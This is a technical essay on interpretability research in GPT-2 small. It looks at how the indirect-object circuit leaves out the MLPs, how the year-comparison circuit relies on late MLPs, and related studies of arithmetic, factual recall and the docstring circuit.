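Wang and colleagues described the circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. That figure doesn't include the MLPs, all 12 of which kept running at every position during the faithfulness test. By the weight counts given earlier, the MLPs and the circuit's 26 heads together hold about 73% of the weights in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers. The 87% faithfulness result therefore shows that these heads are nearly enough for the task when all the MLPs are still running.

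The team's stricter criterion, completeness, was meant to catch missing components. Removing any set of the circuit's heads from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing it from the whole model. Randomly chosen sets passed this test. A search for bad cases found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete even as an account of heads. But the test couldn't reveal a missing MLP, because all 12 MLPs were running in both the circuit and the whole model in every comparison.

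Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, and reported the results in a comment under the team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*. Causal scrubbing replaces the inputs to every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis with inputs from another example, here a prompt with the same template and different names. The model kept 50% of its logit difference when he allowed MLPs on every path between the circuit's heads, and 22% when he kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit.

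The gap of 28 percentage points roughly indicates how much of the signal between heads depends on MLPs. The results varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 60% of the full logit difference, but with 100 prompts the uncertainty in each average is only about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is more striking because the second version was more permissive in some respects, allowing paths through any head or MLP into several of the heads' inputs. Variengien thought the results showed that the explanation was less good than the 87% had suggested, but they weren't low enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

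Even the version with MLPs gave 50% rather than 87%, and he suggested two reasons. Replacing an output with one from another prompt does more damage than replacing it with an average. Causal scrubbing also controls separate paths, whereas the faithfulness test controls whole nodes, so a Name Mover at the final position still receives the correct output of an Induction Head at the second "John", even though the circuit has no direct connection between them. An unsigned assessment, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, reports that Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit's faithfulness fell below 50% under other ways of ablating the rest of the model.

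### What averaging preserves

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference prompts. The companion post describes how this misled the team in an early version of the work. They had averaged over prompts from the task itself, all of which repeat a name, and found that knocking out the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had little effect. The average output still indicated that some name was repeated, though not which one, and this was enough to keep the rest of the circuit working. The heads' importance became clear when the team switched to reference prompts with three different names.

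They took the average separately for each template to preserve the grammar of the sentence, so a knockout leaves in place any information that is the same in every prompt of a template. Suppose an MLP writes 4 units of "a person's name comes next" at the final position of every such prompt. Its average output is 4, so a knockout replaces 4 with 4 and shows no effect, even if the model couldn't make a sensible prediction without that information.

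Setting the output to zero would remove the 4 units, but the logit difference would not change, because both names' scores would fall by the same amount. If MLPs contribute much to making the model expect a name, neither the knockouts nor the logit difference would show it. The team accepted this limit because they wanted to isolate the choice between the two names.

### Knocking out the MLPs

Wang and colleagues did test the MLPs, in Appendix J of their paper. They knocked out each of the 12 MLP layers in turn to measure its total effect on the logit difference, and used path patching to measure its direct effect on the logits. They plotted both sets of results but commented only on the knockouts.

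Knocking out MLP0, the first MLP layer, reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave the wrong name a higher probability. None of the other 11 MLP layers seemed to play a big role when the team knocked it out alone. But when they knocked out all 11 at once, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, which they described as similar to the effect of knocking out MLP0 alone. At −1.1, the model gives "John" about three times the probability of "Mary".

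With all 144 heads but only the first MLP, the model fails the task, while with 26 heads and every MLP it keeps 87% of its score. The later MLPs therefore matter a great deal as a group, even though each seems to matter little on its own.

This has several possible explanations. One is redundancy, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a model in which two identical circuits run in parallel, so that performance is lost only when both are removed. The effects of the layers may also simply add up. The total loss is 4.66, so an average loss of 0.42 from each of the 11 layers would account for all of it. Finally, replacing 11 layers with averages may produce a residual stream unlike anything in the heads' training, so the heads might fail even if the MLPs contribute nothing specific to this task. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

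The team had direct evidence of redundancy among the heads, because knocking out all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching without the Name Movers, they found that other heads had taken over. They picked the eight with the largest effects that didn't already belong to another class and called them Backup Name Movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the subject, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

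In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained part of this compensation by studying head 10.7, one of the Negative Name Movers. When earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, this head attends to the word and lowers its score. Without the Name Movers, the model no longer strongly predicts "Mary", so the head has less to suppress. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, head 10.7 even began to raise the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues estimated that the two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the compensation on this task. The Backup Name Movers work differently.

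The cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But McDougall and colleagues also found the suppression behaviour in models trained without dropout, so dropout is probably not the whole explanation.

Such compensation makes single knockouts an unreliable measure of importance, because a component that normally does a job can seem unimportant if something else takes over when it is removed. When knocking out the Name Movers had a surprisingly small effect, the team investigated and found eight more heads for the circuit. The MLP results gave at least as much reason to investigate, since knocking out 11 layers together eliminated the whole effect. The team could have knocked out the layers in smaller groups, or repeated the path patching with some of them missing, but they left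 "a more precise investigation" of the MLPs for future work.

### The first MLP as an extension of the embedding

Researchers now often treat MLP0 in GPT-2 small as an extension of the token embedding, which would explain why it mattered so much more than the other layers did individually. This is plausible because MLP0 processes each token position separately, and its input contains only the token and position embeddings and the output of the first 12 heads. To the extent that those heads add little, MLP0's output depends mainly on the current token. It then works like a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, giving later layers a second and possibly more useful vector for each token.

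The model might need a second vector because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. The vector for "Mary" has to represent the word as input and also detect when the model should predict it. MLP0 could free later heads from this constraint by giving them a vector for "Mary" that only has to represent the word as input.

McDougall and colleagues call the output of MLP0 the model's "effective embedding", and they used it in place of the token embedding when they analysed head 10.7. They passed each vocabulary entry through MLP0, then through the head's output matrix and the unembedding, to see which words' scores the head would lower if it attended to that entry. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the entry itself was among the ten words whose scores the head lowered most. They did a similar calculation for attention, pairing the unembedding vector of a predicted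 word with the MLP0 output of each word in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of predicted words, the strongest match was the word itself. Using MLP0's output as the head's input therefore gives a clear and simple description of the head. This supports reading MLP0 as an embedding, but only indirectly, because the calculation doesn't show how much later layers still take from the original token embedding.

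Wang and colleagues had already relied on MLP0 in this way. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a Name Mover's output matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time for each of the three Name Movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. The test shows that a Name Mover converts the stream after MLP0 into a name, but it does not cover the earlier step from the word to that stream, which MLP0 helps to carry out. Variengien later made this dependence on MLP0 explicit in his second causal-scrubbing test, which linked the Name Movers' keys and values to MLP0 at the positions of the two names.

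If MLP0 is part of the embedding, knocking it out by averaging its output over many prompts with different names replaces the vector for "Mary" with one for a typical name, so later heads can no longer properly tell the names apart. Almost any task that depends on the identity of words would suffer in the same way, so we would learn little from the knockout about how the model finds indirect objects. This doesn't fully explain the result, though, because losing the identity of the names should bring the logit difference close to 0, whereas the knockout made it negative. Perhaps the model falls back on copying names without checking for repetition, which would favour the subject because it appears twice, but the appendix includes no test of this.

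MLP0 runs after two of the circuit's Duplicate Token Heads, 0.1 and 0.10, which are also in layer 0. At the second "John", it receives their signal that the name is a repeat, and it may change that signal on its way to the S-Inhibition Heads. MLP0 may act mostly as an extended embedding in general, but it could still have a more specific role in this task. The extended embedding idea also doesn't explain the later MLPs, whose joint removal caused the fall to −1.1 while MLP0 was still running.

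### How serious the omission was

Wang and colleagues were open about leaving the MLPs out of their analysis. Just after describing the circuit in the main text, they wrote that they did not intervene on MLPs in any of their experiments and that the model cannot perform the task without its MLPs after the first layer. They listed the effect of MLPs among the things they did not understand and put the measurements in an appendix. Most of the evidence against a head-only reading of the circuit comes from the paper itself.

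Their method also suited their question, which was how information about the names moves between positions. If a head writes a signal at the second "John", two MLPs alter it there, and an S-Inhibition Head then reads it, the signal has still moved from the second "John" to the final "to" in a single step. Treating the MLPs as part of the connection maps such steps correctly, and freezing them could have hidden heads that belong on the map. The prompts that confused the model by repeating both names are evidence that the map captures something real about how the model works.

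The circuit is weaker as an explanation of how the model performs the whole task, though Wang and colleagues also present it as one. They count neurons among the possible nodes of a circuit, and they measure its performance by knocking out every node outside it. If the 12 MLPs count as nodes, they should have been knocked out too. Appendix J suggests that the circuit would then have failed, since even the full set of heads scored −1.1 when MLP0 was the only MLP running. The 87% supports a narrower claim, that these 26 heads account for most of what the heads contribute to choosing between the two names.

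This distinction became more important as other researchers reused the circuit. Some have used the list of heads as the correct answer when testing automatic methods. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents a method that traces whole paths from the embeddings to the logits, and reports that it recovers the "canonical circuit" for this task. Others have reanalyzed the task with features as nodes, which lets them examine what the MLPs contribute.

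The choice of task helped hide the problem. The team explains in the companion post that it chose indirect object identification largely because the task is crisp and algorithmic, and so easier to interpret. They called this "streetlight interpretability", because it means looking where the light is good, and warned that the task is probably unrepresentative of language-model behaviour. Because the Name Movers only have to copy a name, an analyst can confirm from their outputs alone that they do. In the year task, path patching with recomputed MLPs would assign the entire effect to the head that brought "32" to the end of the prompt, even if MLPs turned that number into higher scores for later years.

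## Greater-than comparison, where the MLPs do the decisive step

A model can solve the indirect-object task by copying a word from the prompt, but copying doesn't work for the year task because the right answers are numbers above the one in the prompt. Hanna and colleagues studied the year task in the same model as the indirect-object team, also using path patching, and Alexandre Variengien worked on both studies. The main change in method was that the circuit could now include MLPs. The team found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and that the last few MLPs raise the scores of the years above it.

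### The prompts and the two metrics

Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is a century from 11 to 17 and YY is a number from 02 to 98. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number from 33 to 99. The team drew the nouns from a list of 120 that name things that can last, such as a siege, a dynasty or a pilgrimage.

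The team left out every year that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as 1700. In ordinary text, the token "17" is never followed by "00", so the model doesn't learn to predict it. They also left out the first and last remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

They measured performance in two ways, with $p_y$ as the probability the model gives to the two-digit number $y$:

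$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

The start year itself counts as a wrong answer. Suppose that, for the war that began in 1732, a model gives 85% of its probability to the years 33 to 99, 5% to the years 00 to 32 and 10% to other tokens. Its probability difference is 80%. A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without using the start year. It would score zero on the second metric, because it gives zero probability to both 33 and 31.

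On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely answer was valid every time. Its probabilities jumped just after the start year and dropped 15 to 20 years later, probably because the wars and dynasties in its training text had typical lengths.

For the patching experiments, the team made a second version of each prompt by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01", which is below every start year in the data. Given this input, a component that normally raises the years above 32 will raise the years above 01, so the wrong answers from 02 to 32 also gain and the probability difference falls. The swap should have the largest effect when the start year is late, because it wrongly favours 89 numbers for a start year of 90 but only four for 05.

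The probability difference also falls when the model gives more probability to words that aren't numbers, so in principle it could reveal a component that makes the model predict a year. The logit difference between two names could not do this. But the 01 prompts have the same wording as the originals, so such a component writes nearly the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes little. Like the indirect-object study, this one covers how the model chooses among the candidate answers but not how it comes to predict that kind of answer.

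### MLPs among the candidates

Hanna and colleagues took all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs as candidates because the residual stream at the final position is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of these components. The embeddings at that position contain no information about YY because the final token is only the century. A search over the 156 components therefore includes everything that directly affects the choice of year.

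The team also defined a direct path more narrowly than Wang and colleagues did, as a path through no other component, not even an MLP. When they patched the direct path from MLP 10 to the scores, the scores received the output MLP 10 computes from the 01 prompt, while the heads and the MLP in layer 11 still received its normal output.

They started from the scores and worked backwards on a set of 490 prompts. At each step, they patched every candidate along all the paths that run through one receiver and on to the scores. For MLP 10, for example, they patched both the path that goes straight from there to the scores and the path that goes through MLP 11. These candidates mattered most:

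| Receiver | Components with the largest effects through it |
|---|---|
| Scores | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; head 9.1 |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8; head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

The final circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, out of 156 candidates. The first step picked out all four MLPs but only one head. The other six heads appeared only at the last step, when the team asked what feeds MLP 8. Many of the heads also affect the scores directly, though less than the MLPs do, so the team added those connections to the circuit.

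To test the circuit, they ran the original prompts along its paths and the 01 prompts everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original 81.7%, and the cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones.

The test that gave the year circuit 89% was stricter in one respect than the test that gave the name circuit 87%. In the name test, all 12 MLPs ran on whatever input reached them. In the year test, an MLP outside the circuit could send only 01 information to the scores and to the circuit's MLPs. The two percentages can't be compared closely, because the tests also used different metrics and replacement values.

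The team also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Those that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original circuit performed very badly. The rest performed better with each component they shared, especially each MLP. A later paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), compared six circuits, including this one and the name circuit, with random ones. It found that the four circuits worked out by hand met its criteria for an ideal circuit to varying degrees.

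The seven heads still ran on normal input in the 72.7% test, so the early MLPs and everything else that prepares that input were intact. In an appendix, the team examined what shapes the information that the heads pick up at the position of the start year. The largest influences were MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. MLP 0 depended on none of those heads, so it probably works from the token embedding alone, which fits the view of MLP 0 as an extension of the embedding. When the team included these parts in the circuit and ran everything outside it on 01 input, except what the heads use as queries, the probability difference was 71.5%.

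MLPs therefore appear in two places in the year circuit. Early MLPs help build a representation of the number at the start year's position, and late MLPs use it at the end of the prompt.

### What the heads and the MLPs write

Hanna and colleagues first found that the heads attend from the final position to the start year's last two digits. They then used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the output matrix, as Wang and colleagues had done with the Name Movers. For a prompt with the start year 1732, the heads' output raises the logit of "32" more than that of any other token.

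Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also in the name circuit, where they are Induction Heads. In the year prompts, the current token "17" appeared earlier in "1732", so an induction head would attend to the token that followed it, "32", and raise its logit. The year task may therefore rely on a general copying mechanism to find the start year, although this is an inference from the overlap between the two lists of heads.

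Unlike the heads, MLPs 9 and 10 each raise the scores of years above the start year and not those below it, as the team found by plotting each layer's output for every start year. MLP 11 does something similar but raises only about the first 50 years after the start, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8 does not separate later years from earlier ones. Like the heads, it mostly affects the score of the start year itself.

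MLP 8 could still matter through the later MLPs. To find out, the team patched each MLP's direct path to the scores and then, separately, its paths through later MLPs in the circuit. The table gives the resulting falls in performance:

| Layer | Direct path patched | Paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last component before the scores, so it has only a direct effect.

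MLP 8 mostly prepares input for the layers above it, MLP 10 mostly changes the scores directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. The team concluded that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 compute the comparison together and in steps, with MLP 8 feeding them. They did not establish what MLP 8 adds to the information from the heads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a later study that analyzes the MLPs feature by feature, also found that MLP 10 matters for this task and receives its information through head 9.1.

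The year circuit is close to the previous section's toy case, where an MLP produces the whole answer from a head's signal. Patching a head along only its direct path has a modest effect, but patching it along the paths through the MLPs disrupts the comparison.

### Why the comparison takes many neurons

The team then patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons in turn and found that most had almost no effect. They applied the logit lens to the few that mattered. None of these neurons computes greater-than, for a reason that follows from the formula for an MLP.

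The start year can change a neuron's activation, but it can't change the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that the activation multiplies. If $a_k(s)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ for start year $s$, and $w_k(y)$ is the amount by which its column raises the score of year $y$, then the neuron adds

$$a_k(s)\, w_k(y)$$

to the score of $y$. A neuron can apply its pattern $w_k$ strongly, weakly or not at all, but the pattern always has the same shape. Greater-than needs a shape that changes, because the boundary between the lowered and the raised years has to move with the start year.

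A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a sum of neurons gets around this. Suppose the possible end years are divided into early, middle and late bins. If the start year is low, the model should lower the early bin and raise the other two. If it is in the middle, the model should lower the first two bins and raise the late one. Neuron A always adds (−1, +1, +1). Neuron B adds (0, −1, 0) multiplied by its strength, which is 0 for a low start year and 2 for a middle one.

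| Start year | Neuron A adds | Neuron B adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (−1, +1, +1) | 0 × (0, −1, 0) = (0, 0, 0) | (−1, +1, +1) |
| Middle | (−1, +1, +1) | 2 × (0, −1, 0) = (0, −2, 0) | (−1, −1, +1) |

Both sums are right, but neither neuron could produce them alone. Neuron A wrongly raises the middle bin when the start year is in the middle, and neuron B never raises any bin. No other single neuron could produce both sums either, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern, and between the two sums the middle entry changes sign while the other two stay the same. Neuron A doesn't depend on the start year, so the comparison comes from how neuron B's strength depends on it. An MLP can compute that dependence only after a head has brought the start year to its position.

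Some of the real neurons resemble these two. Like neuron A, the fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 raises the scores of later years whatever the start year. The third adds nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others, much as neuron B switches on and off. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, where few right answers remain.

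The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons approximated greater-than. They mostly raised the scores of the right years and lowered those of the wrong ones, but the boundary between them was rough. With the top 100 or 200 neurons, the scores jumped consistently between the start year and the year after it.

Simple algebra suggests why ten neurons give only a rough boundary. A sharp boundary can be written as a table with one row for each of the 97 start years from 02 to 98, where each row has −1 for every year up to the start year and +1 for every year above it. Each row differs from the next in exactly one place, and that place is different every time, so the rows are linearly independent. Each neuron can only add multiples of a single pattern to the rows, so reproducing the table exactly would take at least 97 neurons. GPT-2 doesn't need an exact table, so fewer neurons can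 approximate it passably, but a sharp boundary at every start year needs many.

The team checked that these results didn't depend on the logit lens, which ignores the layer normalisation before the scores. They patched the direct paths of the top neurons and measured how the actual scores changed. The effects followed the same pattern and differed only in size. They also found that the comparison was spread over many neurons in the other MLPs.

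This is a fuller account than the indirect-object study gave of any MLP, but it is still partial and covers only one layer. The neurons' output patterns explain how their contributions combine into the answer, but not how each neuron's activation comes to depend on the start year in the right way.

### What a head-only account would have said

If the team had kept the earlier convention, with heads as the only nodes and the MLPs recomputed along the edges, the search would still have found heads, because it would have attributed the effects of the recomputed MLPs to them. It would probably have produced a short list of heads with a high faithfulness score.

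Later searches by other researchers support this guess. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present a fast method for finding circuits and test it on the name task, the year task and a third task. They considered only heads, to be comparable with earlier work, and left the MLPs running. Their best circuit for the year task has 5.5% of the model's heads, about eight of the 144. They report that circuits of this kind can match the full model's performance on all three tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) also reduce the year circuit to its heads and score their method by how many of those heads it recovers.

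A circuit made up only of attention heads can therefore look complete even when MLPs do the comparison. As with the name circuit, a faithfulness test that leaves the MLPs running cannot detect that they are missing from the circuit.

An analyst who checked which tokens the attention heads promote would have noticed that something was missing. This is an inference from the logit-lens results, since Hanna and colleagues did not build a head-only circuit. In the name task, the Name Movers raise "Mary", the right answer, so the check confirms the explanation. In the year task, the heads raise "32" above every other token, which is wrong. A head-only account, in which the model finds the start year and repeats it, would have predicted the wrong output for every prompt. The analyst would have needed another component to explain how the model gets from "32" to "33 or later".

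But an analyst might not make that check, or might describe a head by the task it takes part in. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) describe the year circuit as "year-encoding heads" that feed "comparison heads" in layers 9 to 11, and they call head 9.1 the comparison head. They find that head 4.1 of DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small, attends to the prompt much as head 9.1 of GPT-2 small does, with an average correlation of 0.945. They take this to confirm that the smaller model has kept the comparison mechanism.

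The attention patterns show that both heads read from the start year, but not that either head compares anything. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the components contributing most to the right answers were head 9.1 and MLPs 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small, and head 4.1 and MLPs 4 and 5 in DistilGPT-2. These results fit Hanna and colleagues' account better than they fit the label "comparison head". Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that a full account would have to trace the whole causal chain, which they had not done.

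The label isn't baseless, though, because heads can do some of this work. The table that links the token a head reads to the scores it raises could favour every number above that token. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads in models of several sizes that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". The heads also have what the team call a greater-than bias. Given "third", for example, such a head gives higher scores to later items than to earlier ones. In Pythia-1.4B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 small, the strongest successor head sometimes helped to predict a later item that wasn't the next one. (The team's calculation passes each token through the first MLP before the head reads it, so even this ability depends partly on an MLP.)

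Head 9.1 of GPT-2 small may be an example. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how the model continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In all three tasks, head 9.1 attends strongly to the last item and seems to promote the next one. If it does the same in the year task, it raises "33" after "32", which is a correct answer. But removing the head from the circuit lowered performance by only 28 to 43%, depending on the task, while removing MLP 9 lowered it by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues concluded that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next item.

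GPT-2 small learned how to divide the year task between attention heads and MLPs, and the architecture alone does not determine that split. The architecture requires a head to fetch the start year, but it would have allowed that head to do more of the comparison than the logit lens shows. The claim that the MLPs do the decisive step therefore rests on the experiments. The evidence is good because the MLPs' outputs have the right shape and patching them has the largest effects.

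### What the study left open

Hanna and colleagues were more cautious about how the MLPs compare years than about whether they do. They wrote of the mechanism, "We cannot provide a conclusive answer", but hypothesized that the model represents the years in numerical order and that the MLPs use this order.

The team applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the input to the late MLPs. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors for the different start years lie along a curve in the order of the years. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, has the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, doesn't. The embeddings of the two-digit tokens already have this order, except that the years 02 to 09 form a separate group. The heads seem mainly to bring this structure to the end of the prompt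 and unite the two groups.

However, when the team removed the directions found by PCA, the model's performance changed little. They also used LEACE to erase any information in the heads' output that a linear predictor could use to recover the start year. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Either the MLPs can use information about the year that LEACE doesn't erase, or enough of it reaches them by another route. In either case, the order in the plots is not enough to explain how the model makes the comparison.

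The MLPs may instead work as a lookup table. The heads deliver "32", and the neurons raise the probability of the years that the model has learned to expect after 32, without any general concept of "greater than". The team could not decide between this and a more general ability, and placed GPT-2 small somewhere in between. The three-bin example is compatible with both, because neuron B could respond either to a middle position on an ordered scale or to each middle year separately.

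They then tried the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on prompts with a price range. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. All three variants relied on MLPs 8 to 11 for the comparison, so the MLPs' role is not limited to the original wording.

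Other results are evidence against a general ability to compare numbers. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model always repeated YY, and it used a different set of heads and MLPs. It also used the year circuit on prompts where a higher number is wrong. If a prompt says that something *ended* in 1732 and started in the year "17…", the answer should be below 32, but the model predicted years above it. It made the same mistake with dates BC, where later years have lower numbers. In both cases, path patching showed that the model used the same heads and MLPs as in the original task, and giving them the 01 input improved its answers.

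## Which tasks need MLPs and which are carried by heads

The name-circuit and year-circuit studies differ in both the task and the components the researchers considered, so we can't tell from these two studies alone whether the name circuit lacks MLPs because of the task or because of which components the researchers considered. Studies of other tasks can help, because they combine different kinds of task with different sets of candidate components, and some use models that have no MLPs.

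*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) shows that a model can do the name task without MLPs. Adhikari trained small transformers from scratch on only a symbolic version of the task, and a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs reached perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small, by contrast, fails the task when its MLPs are removed. It learned to pick the right name as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, and its heads read representations that MLPs helped to build.

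### Arithmetic

Early results on arithmetic resemble the year circuit. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) tested both attention layers and MLPs in models with billions of parameters. They ran each model on two short arithmetic problems with different answers, copied one layer's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the prediction changed. Attention carried the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where a group of MLPs produced the result.

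In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that such MLPs contain a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. To take an invented example, suppose that for "56 + 14" one neuron adds 2 to the score of every number from 65 to 75, and another adds 2 to the score of every number that ends in 0. Only 70 gets both increases, so it scores highest, although neither neuron computes the sum. The neurons of MLP 10 in the year task combine in much the same way.

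Later, in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits among attention heads and individual MLP neurons together. They studied three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that accept both images and text, using five tasks, including two-number sums and factual recall, each in a text version and an image version. For every head and MLP neuron at every token position, they estimated how much the logit difference would change if that component's output were replaced with its output on a prompt with a different answer. They started each circuit with the highest-scoring components and added more until it reached 80% faithfulness.

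The text circuits needed 7% of the components on average, and the image circuits needed 15%. The two circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components. The faithfulness test was stricter for the heads than the one for the name circuit, because every neuron outside the circuit also received its value from a prompt with a different answer, so a set of heads could not pass by relying on neurons that the search had left out.

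### Modular addition and multiplication

Addition modulo a number works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. On a clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

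The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add them:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For the clock example, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. The identity multiplies values from two different tokens, but a head with a fixed attention pattern can only output a weighted sum of them. An MLP can turn sums into products because a curved function of $u+v$ contains a term in $uv$, as in $(u+v)^2 = u^2 + v^2 + 2uv$, and other neurons can cancel the $u^2$ and $v^2$ terms.

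Heads can also multiply to some extent, since a head's output is an attention weight times a vector and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues therefore attributed the products to the attention and MLP layers together. This is a weaker claim about MLPs than the one for the year task, but it still means that they do part of the central computation.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, extended the analysis to multiplication by training a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to multiply modulo 165. They built on an earlier account in which the MLP multiplies the representations of the two numbers and the output matrix picks the matching answer. That account requires every multiplication to be reversible, which isn't true when the modulus has several factors. Modulo 15, for example, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so multiplication by 3 isn't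 reversible.

The team proposed that the model first identifies which of eight classes the product belongs to, based on the factors it shares with 165, and then compares candidate answers within that class. They attributed the first step to attention, which they found routes numbers differently depending on their class. If this is right, attention does more than bring the two numbers together. The three hypotheses they tested concern the embeddings, the attention layer and the scores, so the claim that the MLP does the multiplication relies mainly on the earlier account.

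### Factual recall

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model must recall a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied such prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer. Then they restored the original output of a few attention layers or MLPs at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLPs in the middle layers raised the probability of the correct answer much more than restoring attention layers did.

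The subject's last token comes well before the end of the prompt, so a head must still carry the result to the position where the model predicts the next word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this second half in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked attention between chosen positions, layer by layer, and watched when the prediction failed. They concluded that recall has three steps:

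1. Early MLPs enrich the representation of the subject at its last token, adding many attributes of the Space Needle besides its location.
2. Attention carries the relation, here "is in the city of", to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject.

This mostly fits the routing view, in which heads move information and MLPs transform it. But the extracting heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the MLPs don't hold all the knowledge.

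A head-only study of factual recall could also miss the role of MLPs without any sign of the error. In the year task the heads raise the wrong answer, "32", but in factual recall an extracting head may raise the right one, "Seattle". Path patching with recomputed MLPs would find that head and probably others that feed it. The list of heads could then look like a full explanation, even though MLPs had added the city to the subject's representation. This is an inference from the three steps above, but it suggests that a head writing the right answer is good evidence of copying only when the answer is already in the prompt.

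### The docstring circuit

The circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described in 2023 could contain only heads, because their model, a four-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code, had no MLPs. The circuit predicts the next argument name in a docstring, a description that often comes with a Python function and lists its arguments in order. If the arguments are "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files".

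The model could also have solved the task by counting lines or ruling out names already used in the docstring. To exclude these methods, Heimersheim and Janiak added extra argument names to the definition. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, and the logit difference averaged only 0.5. They then replaced chosen names with random words and patched one head's output at a time from the altered run into the original run.

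Head 1.4 moves information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 moves it on to "files", so the position of "files" records which name came before it. Head 1.4 also fetches "size" from the docstring to the end of the prompt. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this information to attend to "files" in the definition and copy it. As in the name task, the model has to find the answer in the prompt but doesn't have to compute a new one.

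The docstring circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for circuit-analysis software, notes that Heimersheim and Janiak got their overall score by patching whole heads, not the specific connections between them. Since the model had no MLPs, the missing half must involve other heads or connections. So when a head-only circuit fails to recover a model's full performance, that is not, by itself, evidence that MLPs are responsible.

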